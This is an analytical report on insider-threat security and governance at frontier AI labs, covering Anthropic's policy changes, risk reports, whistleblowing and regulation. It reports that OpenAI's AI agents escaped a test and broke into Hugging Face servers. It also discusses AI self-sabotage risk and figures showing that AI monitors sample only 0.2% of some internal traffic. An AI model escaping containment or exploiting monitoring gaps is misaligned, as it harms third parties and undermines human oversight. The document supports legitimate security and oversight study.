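Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would delete a model's weights if the model needed ASL-3 security and the company could provide neither that nor an adequate substitute. It therefore mattered which attackers the standard covered.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote that had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all insiders working for a state and all other "sophisticated" insiders.

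Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access instead of skill, which makes the word misleading. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Insiders with neither are "basic". An engineer who can request an hour on a server that runs the model is therefore a sophisticated risk, even if the engineer has never stolen anything and makes a clumsy attempt. The basic category would include a sales assistant who tries to reach the weights through a colleague's unlocked laptop.

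The standard therefore still covered some employees, but not those who would find theft easiest. The name is also confusing because ASL-3 sounds like RAND's SL3. RAND meant SL3 to stop a disgruntled employee with real access, but ASL-3 includes no such commitment.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened its ASL-3 requirements just before it had to meet them. About a week after the change, which Anthropic called a minor revision, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic doubted it could meet the earlier wording.

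Anthropic explained its reasons in a list of changes, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces. For weapons, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought these employees added little to the risk.

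This argument is based on how few people could steal the weights, and it leaves out how many could use them afterward. If one employee posted the weights online, everyone would have access to a model without safeguards, and the company could not take it back, whereas it can often fix a jailbreak. A small group also doesn't guarantee a small risk, since one compromised person is enough. Anthropic may still be right that jailbreaks are the more likely route, since thousands of people look for them and few employees would want to help strangers do harm. That is a reason to rank insider theft second, but the footnote removed it from the standard altogether.

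ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic argued that the main danger from these models was sabotage by the AI itself inside the company, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing weights. That argument is reasonable for theft, but it doesn't cover tampering by an employee, although the same person might well have the access to do both.

After the change, Anthropic could declare that it met ASL-3 without showing that it could stop a trusted engineer. The change did not require the company to drop any protection, and its list of controls still includes two-person approval for access to the weights.

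### Anthropic's policy since 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused to build better protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company still uses ASL-3 to describe its current protections, but it no longer defines future protections as lists of required controls. Instead, it says developers should make a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

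Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter about insiders than ASL-3 was. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should get no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. This would mean restricting and monitoring everyone, including the chief executive, and protecting against outsiders at roughly the level of RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

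The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the inclusion of the chief executive but called the document as a whole "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also asked who would decide whether a company's argument was strong, since the company currently does. He read the February version as requiring protection against insiders. That seems too generous, at least for the July version, which lists such protection among its recommendations. In the column for Anthropic's own plans, the nearest equivalents are research projects and better records.

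The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document, gives dates for those plans. Anthropic (2026) aims to move towards what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. In that state, it would keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. By 1 July 2027, it aims to have made most of a long list of improvements intended to protect its weights and training from attack. The public version leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers.

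A system of this kind might have helped Google catch Ding sooner. But false alarms would be at least as big a problem as in the trials at ordinary companies, because the system would search far more records. The roadmap doesn't specify how many planted insiders the system should find, or how many harmless employees it may flag. Almost any progress would meet the roadmap's goal of "moving toward" comprehensive records.

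One goal on the roadmap, "World-class internal red-teaming", did have a clear test. Anthropic set out to build an automated system that found more weaknesses than the people who compete for the company's rewards. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that it succeeded in October 2026. The company tested the system on 24 combinations of eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of the filters that block such requests. The system did better than the best human entry in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

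This is a good result for safety evaluation, but it is not evidence of whether an intruder could steal the weights, because the system attacked the model's filters and not the company's networks, offices or staff. A reader who saw only the heading could easily think the test covered theft of the weights.

The archive also shows that in February 2026 Anthropic listed seven possible security research projects, including a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs, with set criteria, monitoring and reporting rules. By April it had chosen two other projects. One was a small mock-up of its research environment under extreme security. The other was a way to verify that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help detect someone swapping or altering a released model. Anthropic may vet staff in high-risk jobs continuously even though it didn't choose the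 trial as a research project.

By October, Anthropic had prototypes of both. While building the second, it began digitally signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. Work on the mock-up was slower. In May, Anthropic postponed the first stage from the middle of the month to the end of September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements, and the finished prototype largely left out physical security. The public can see this only because Anthropic keeps its old targets online. That makes the roadmap more useful than a policy without dates, even though Anthropic can change it at any time.

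### What Anthropic has admitted

Under the new policy, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The second is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), focuses on the report's security content.

Sophisticated insiders were still outside the scope of ASL-3, along with states using newly discovered flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, could currently stop such attackers. The admission about its own defences is strong evidence because it doesn't make the company look good. The statement about competitors is weaker evidence because Anthropic can't inspect them, though it fits outside experts' informal estimates of the industry's security.

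The Risk Report listed ten controls on the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave, approval by two people for access, software that allows only approved programs to run, and hourly identity checks for people with powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten and did not indicate which six. The redactions are sensible because a list of exceptions would help thieves, but readers can't judge the controls without the caveats. For example, an exemption for a few senior engineers could make two-person approval ineffective.

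The figures on monitoring were more specific. Anthropic uses AI models to review what other models do inside the company. In one category of internal traffic involving software tools, the reviewing model saw only 0.2 per cent of requests. If the system picks requests at random, the chance that it checks at least one of n harmful requests is:

1 − 0.998^n

The chance is about 18 per cent for 100 requests and about 86 per cent for 1,000, and the monitor would still have to recognise that something was wrong. Coverage was better elsewhere, and the system looks mainly for misbehaving models, not disloyal staff. Still, outsiders can use a figure like this to work out what a control can catch, which they can't do with a list entry such as "monitoring with anomaly detection".

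Anthropic also let a staff member from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spend three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to get around this monitoring system. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. This is one of the few published cases of an outsider red-teaming a control inside an AI company.

The Risk Report describes two failures involving contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside suppliers rated and tested models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Only the suppliers had vetted these people. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging of what they would have blocked, so nobody noticed for 11 months. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

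In the other case, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off this access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data. In April, outside accounts described unauthorised access to Mythos through a contractor, which may be the same incident.

Anthropic's ninety-minute response was fast, but that time is counted from when the company found out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks before an outside tip alerted Anthropic. A red team would record those weeks as the detection time. As in Ding's case at Google, a person noticed what the company's systems had missed.

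Employees are the best check on whether a Risk Report is accurate, since they can compare it with what they see at work. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to give the full version to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with a few redactions. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance received the full version. The company is growing and wants to limit who knows its most sensitive details, as insider-threat specialists advise. The change also means that fewer people can check the full report for false statements.

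### OpenAI's statements and its former staff

OpenAI has published less about insiders than Anthropic has. It did say in June 2024 that internal and external red teams imitated attackers to test its research systems, and that an outside firm had carried out a penetration test, but it didn't publish the results. Its safety framework adds little detail on security, as Nevo found.

A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), gives a less favourable account. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been raising security concerns, including with top executives and the board, since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. They thought the controls were lax enough for outsiders,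 including foreign governments, to learn about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

The most specific complaint was about OpenAI keeping most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with read access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and confusing structure may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Research notes on GitHub and Slack raised similar concerns.

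A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was one of the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and states. The company said the shared store didn't contain all its code, its model weights or the critical details of its models, and that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls.

Anonymous former employees may have grievances and may not know what has changed since they left. But in its reply, OpenAI disputes how much the shared store exposed, not that it existed. Both accounts could be true if the weights were well protected and many algorithmic insights were not, which is the pattern RAND's researchers would expect.

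The company also appears to have decided that its security needed improvement. Reuters' sources said that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had taken charge of an effort to secure its internal systems. One of them said that in August 2026 he moved a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work. Staff had not yet found the recording device, so the discovery can't have prompted the move.

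### Hiring spies to catch spies

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of how technology companies are responding to foreign spying. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and keeps some projects in closed-off areas of its offices behind turnstiles. A former FBI agent of almost 24 years runs its corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it had strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

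At Meta, the group working on the most advanced AI has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Some of this reporting relies on unnamed sources, but hiring, turnstiles and closed buildings are easier for journalists to confirm than software controls. They also cost money, so they are better evidence of a company's commitment to security than a policy is, but they are poor evidence that the company would catch a spy. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, but their old employers relied heavily on screening methods that a private company can't copy.

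In filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic said it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

Companies have an incentive to include every conceivable danger in such filings, because investors can sue over concealed risks. A warning that something might happen therefore means little, but this statement describes something that has happened, and Anthropic could be liable if it were false. It is good evidence that false applicants are a real problem at AI companies, and it supports spending money on identity checks. It doesn't reveal how many there were, whether a foreign government sent them, or whether any got the job. It also covers only the applicants Anthropic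 noticed, and the company may have missed others.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels, which makes it easy to compare with outside advice. It set SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. These are recommendations for future models and don't show which level Google has reached. Ding's trial revealed far more about how Google monitored its staff than the framework does.

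Meta's February 2025 framework relied mainly on limiting access. If a model posed a "high" risk, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team, with protection against hacking and theft. If the risk were "critical", Meta would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. Limiting access is a sensible precaution against insiders, but the framework set no maximum size for either group.

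In August 2025, xAI stated in its framework that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker not working for a state from stealing critical information about its models. Taken literally, this claim is stronger than Anthropic's because it covers a disgruntled engineer, though xAI probably had outside hackers in mind. That same month, xAI sued the engineer it accused of copying files about Grok. If the accusation is true, its security failed to stop someone the statement appeared to cover.

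### Ratings of the frameworks

Several organisations grade these documents. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored companies' risk management. Anthropic got 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. In an index published the same month, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each.

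The two organisations agree on who is at the top, but this doesn't independently confirm good security, because both relied largely on what companies had published. Their ratings also covered much more than theft and insiders. A company with excellent security would score badly if its policy was short, and a detailed policy could earn a good score even where security was weak. The ratings are most useful for comparing how much companies promise and explain. They are well over a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned it first place.

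### Offers of help from Washington

The US government's approach so far is voluntary for companies. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, to help them secure the most advanced AI. Under section 4(c), these partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, intelligence about threats, and better protection for data centres.

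Section 4(c) allows both the vetting help that Gekker and colleagues wanted and the government red-teaming that Nevo proposed, which is the closest the government has come to providing them. But because the section uses the word "may", agencies could meet the deadline without doing either.

The wording about red-teaming is also ambiguous, because the memorandum does not define "joint AI red-team exercises". They could be attacks on a company's defences or attempts to make a model misbehave. The first reading fits the section's purpose of protecting AI technology from theft. But the section also mentions malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. Testing protection against that would mean sending requests to the model, which doesn't require breaking into anything.

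The 120 days ended in early October 2026. Neither the agencies nor the companies appear to have announced a joint exercise or a vetting arrangement since then. Secrecy may be the reason, since a company would be unlikely to publicize that the National Security Agency had broken into its servers. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a related process between officials and AI companies as largely confidential. The lack of announcements is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened, but without them outsiders cannot credit the memorandum with any improvement.

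An executive order signed on 2 June 2026 also relies on voluntary participation. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The arrangement must include protection against insider risk, which is a useful precaution because officials and contractors who handle an unreleased model become insiders too. The order rules out using this part to create compulsory licences for AI models.

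*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that voluntary arrangements are not enough and that the government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision for the companies. The strongest reason for this view is that a company doesn't suffer all the harm from a theft. If a stolen model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will have no connection with the company, so companies will tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

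### Binding rules in Europe and California

The EU and California have gone further, though neither tells companies exactly how to test their defences or check their staff.

| Rule | Does it cover insiders? | Does it call for attacks on the company's own defences? | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Yes, through help with vetting | Possibly, through joint exercises | No |
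| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Yes, when the government gets early access to a model | No, it tests models' hacking abilities | No |
| EU AI Act | Not by name | Not by name | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes, including background checks | Yes | Only those that sign it |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, "internal or external parties" | No | Yes, but mostly to their own published plans |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the computers they run on with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. It also requires adversarial testing of the models, but this evaluates their safety rather than the developer's security. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

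The code of practice gives more detail on what "adequate" might mean. A company that signs must design its security to protect against insiders as well as other adversaries. It must also check the backgrounds of people who could gain access to unreleased weights, and test its security through reviews and red-teaming. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another way.

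The code is therefore the most specific of these rules on both measures, but it leaves open how thorough they must be. A background check could be a search of criminal records or a six-month investigation, and a red team could have a week or half a year. A regulator would have to ask what the red team's goal was, how long it had, and whether anyone repeated the attack after the fixes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by "internal or external parties". The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about whether a company is complying.

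A published promise is now much more valuable as evidence, because breaking it is illegal. But companies choose what to promise. It is very hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to carry out "appropriate" checks on staff, while a company that promises to rescreen certain employees every six months could break the law by being a month late. The law may therefore encourage vaguer promises. Companies can also leave out details that would endanger their security, as long as they explain in general terms why.

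Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the state, only if it leads to death or injury. The EU code treats any serious security breach, including the theft of weights, as reportable even if nobody is hurt, normally within five days. If public statistics on the theft of AI models ever appear, they are therefore more likely to come from Europe. Under either rule, thefts that companies don't notice will go unreported.

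### Who checks the companies

A rule's effectiveness depends on how well someone checks that companies follow it. Under current arrangements, the company usually chooses who does the checking, what they check, or both.

Anthropic sets out one way to make such checks more credible. Its outside reviewers see the Risk Report without most of the public redactions, judge whether those redactions were reasonable, and publish their conclusions, including any disagreement. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company avoids those whose income depends entirely on companies like itself, which would rule out many firms that sell red-teaming. Anthropic has to arrange a full review only when its models have reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps govern the company asks for one.

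These reviewers assess a document and its reasoning. They could notice that a claim about insiders lacks evidence, but they don't test the claim by attacking the company. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its policy. That review covers procedure, so the company could pass it even if a red team had just stolen the model weights.

The CBEST tests of British financial firms are a more demanding model, because regulators oversee them and publish the common weaknesses without naming the firms. A similar scheme for AI would let the public learn how developers perform as a group without showing thieves which one to target. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a finding described. A regulator might therefore have to delay publication until the flaws were fixed, or combine several years of results.

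Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them and what they could see. The proposal would help security most by settling whether those evaluators could order a red-team exercise that the company didn't want.

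## What tighter security costs

A red-team exercise takes money and some staff time, but most of the burden of tighter security falls on the people who work under it. Tighter security can slow their research, drive some of them away, and make them less willing to speak up. Little of the evidence on these effects comes from AI companies, and the best measurements come from studies of patents, universities and ordinary workplaces.

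### Slower research

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 patent applications secret. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) found that these orders reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones, and made inventions harder to bring to market. The orders also seem to have achieved their purpose of keeping the technology out of public view.

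Williams (2013) measured a similar effect in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. Celera, a private company, sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project did and restricted use of its data for up to two years. Later research and product development on those genes was 20 to 30 per cent lower than on comparable genes whose data had always been public.

Both studies measured what happens when outsiders can't use an idea. Compartments inside an AI company keep ideas from colleagues, who can ask a manager for access, so the loss may be smaller. But it could be larger if the best ideas come from combining work in several areas.

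The Manhattan Project is the usual historical example, and both supporters and opponents of tighter security can cite it. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded the army to let them discuss the whole project with one another. They tested a bomb little more than two years after the laboratory opened. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who took part in those discussions, passed the design to the Soviet Union.

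How much approvals slow research depends mostly on how long requests wait, not on how long approvers spend on them. If an experiment takes three days and the researcher then waits a day for permission to start the next, she finishes 15 experiments in 60 working days instead of 20, even if each approval takes the approver only five minutes. If permission came within an hour, she would finish 19. A company can therefore avoid much of the loss by having approvers on duty, or by requiring approval only for rare actions such as copying model weights.

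Competition makes companies reluctant to accept even small delays. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports one example from a letter that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter, citing The New York Times, says two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

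Companies do sometimes accept delay. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. Fear of what AI systems might do, rather than fear of theft, prompted those pledges. A company also gives up less by slowing down if its rivals do the same.

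Security can protect a company's lead as well as reduce it. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of its rivals, and tighter security slows its research by 10 per cent, or about 1.2 months a year. If a major leak would erase the whole lead, the added security must cut the yearly chance of such a leak by at least 15 percentage points (1.2 divided by 8) to make up for the delay. That is a big reduction, so a company thinking only about its competitors might reasonably refuse. If it also counted the harm a thief could do to the public, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

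### Researchers from abroad

Security measures that put off foreign researchers would affect a large part of the AI workforce. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), by MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank, tracked researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The figures are four years old and include universities as well as companies, and a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. Even so, American AI research depends heavily on people from China, the country that American security officials worry about most.

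The China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, gives some idea of how such people react to suspicion. In *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021), Lee and Li surveyed 1,949 scientists of Chinese and non-Chinese descent at American universities. About 51 per cent of the Chinese group felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 per cent of the others. About 42 per cent felt that the government had racially profiled them, compared with 9 per cent.

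For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities about the consequences of tighter security. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had held them) | 45% |
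| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology | 89% |

People who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving never go. *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, provides better evidence of actual harm because it is based on scientists' publications instead of their opinions. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began investigating scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. Afterwards, American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those whose foreign colleagues were elsewhere.

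A company's background check is less frightening than a criminal investigation, so these results probably overstate how AI researchers would react to ordinary screening. They are a better guide to what might happen if staff came to believe their employer suspected them because of where they were born. A researcher who left for that reason could also take algorithmic insights to a foreign competitor without stealing any files.

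### What the law says about nationality

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating based on national origin. It has an exception for jobs that require a government security clearance, but few jobs at AI companies require one. A separate immigration law prohibits most employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents in hiring or firing, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. The immigration law doesn't give this protection to people on temporary work visas, though they can still complain of discrimination based on national origin.

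Under export controls, showing certain controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as exporting it to that person's country, so a company may need to ask about citizenship and apply for a licence. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt from these rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export rules as a reason to demand unnecessary documents from non-citizens, including permanent residents.

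Screening employees by conduct and access avoids most of the problems with screening by national origin. A company might ask everyone who can approve copying the model weights whether they have outside paid work, debts or obligations that could conflict with the job. An engineer born in Texas and one born in Shanghai would get the same questions, and either could lose access for hiding a second job. A company that screened by origin would question only the engineer from Shanghai. Even a neutral rule, such as one against frequent family visits abroad, can cause legal problems if it affects one group much more than others and the company has no good business reason for it.

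Country of origin is also a poor way to find spies. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are real threats, and 2,000 of the staff, including four of the threats, come from one foreign country. Extra checks on everyone from that country would miss the fifth threat, and only one in 500 of the people checked would be a threat. That is twice the rate among all staff, whereas the imperfect screen in the earlier 5,000-person example raised the rate to about one in 64.

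The one serious argument for closer attention to foreign staff is that some governments threaten emigrants' relatives at home. This pressure is real and doesn't depend on the employee's character. But a threatened employee needs to be able to tell the company without losing their job, and will probably keep quiet if the company already treats people from their country as suspects.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

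An insider-threat programme looks for staff who share confidential material with outsiders, but staff may also talk to outsiders to report a danger. News broke at the start of October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently.

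OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to the company, they did so more than once and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that it gave to NPR, OpenAI wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has not published details of the alleged violations. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

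The researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak has said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

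Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. The disappearing messages are weak evidence, because both someone leaking secrets and an honest investigator worried about hackers would want to use them. The messages also make it harder for either side to prove its case. OpenAI had reason to worry about spies, since its staff found the recording device at about the same time, but no public evidence connects the researchers to it.

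If Wang's account is accurate, better access control would have prevented her part of the dispute. Permission to read someone else's email could expire automatically after a few weeks. Written rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator, with a named person to approve exceptions, might have prevented much of the rest. The researchers asked OpenAI for such rules.

The former employees also said that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible, but dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published figures on how many concerns staff raised before and after. Such fear would harm security as well as safety, because a tip exposed Linwei Ding at Google after automated monitoring had failed to, and staff at OpenAI had warned of lax security for years. The House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns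 or for talking to safety groups, and requested an answer by 13 November.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Under California's SB 53, employers can't use a policy or contract to stop some AI employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that what they report is true. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that they must give the person who made a report monthly updates.

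The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 have large gaps. The risk an employee reports must be that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to a California State Assembly committee document, although contractors were involved in several of the known security failures at AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the protections cover only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law.

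The law also offers limited protection to people in Korbak's position. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or investigators inside the company, but does not mention nonprofit evaluators or journalists. An employee who took a concern straight to METR or Redwood Research might therefore have no protection under it.

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal protections for private-sector workers are generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, while many dangers from AI are not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris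 Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues are campaigning for stronger laws, but they are right that the federal proposals set a much lower threshold for protection than California does.

Confidentiality and whistleblowing are easier to reconcile than the OpenAI dispute suggests. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. A company could likewise promise never to punish staff for reporting to named outside bodies, while still forbidding them to send model designs to anyone else. A spy could pretend to be a whistleblower, but would gain little from sending secrets to a regulator. The company could also require someone outside the security department to approve any search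 of an employee's messages.

### Does monitoring make people behave worse?

Some research suggests that surveillance can encourage the misconduct it is meant to prevent. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, damage property and steal office equipment. Employers may simply monitor badly behaved staff more closely, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which about 200 people did tasks that gave them a chance to cheat. Those told they were under surveillance cheated more.

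Thiel and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people who feel watched may feel less responsible for deciding what is right and leave that to the watcher. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

The effect looks small across a wider range of studies. *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined many of them and found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and harmful behaviour at work, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that gives 0.008, so monitoring accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences in behaviour. Monitored staff were also slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and their work was no better.

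Targeted monitoring can reduce theft. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that flagged suspicious transactions. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because thieves left.

The difference between the results of the cheating experiment and the restaurant study is useful to an AI company, though neither is strong evidence about spies, who may accept great risks for a foreign government. The restaurant software was used to detect a particular kind of theft, while much workplace monitoring measures how hard people work. Logging every attempt to copy model weights is closer to the restaurant case, and most engineers would probably see why it was necessary. Recording their keystrokes or searching their personal phones would be much harder to justify, and could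 erode the goodwill that leads colleagues to report real concerns.

### The case for bearing these costs

People who favour strict security can accept this evidence and still argue that the drawbacks are worth accepting. A company cannot take back stolen weights, but it can speed up a slow approval process, apologise for a mistaken suspicion, or loosen a rule that turns out to be useless. Staff with access to dangerous models are also well paid and can choose other work if they dislike the conditions. Society already expects people who handle nuclear weapons or classified intelligence to give up some privacy, and arguably should expect the same of people who handle a model that could help someone kill thousands.

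Strict security might protect employees. If a foreign service stole a powerful model through a recruited engineer, the government might respond with much cruder measures against foreign staff than any company would choose in advance. Two-person control also protects honest people from false accusations, because the records show who approved what.

The commercial objection is weaker if someone other than the developer pays. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in protections that individual companies can't justify commercially. If every frontier developer had to meet the same standard, meeting it wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage to domestic rivals, though foreign competitors might still gain.

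This argument is convincing when applied to the few people who can copy or alter a dangerous model's weights, but much less so when applied to a company's few thousand other employees, most of whom could do little damage to the weights.

### The case for lighter security

A company can also reduce its need to trust people by limiting what anyone can do. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put two such technologies among their ten most important priorities. One is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights and data while a computer processes them. The other is a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights. The experts rated personnel vetting as cost-effective but did not include it in the top ten.

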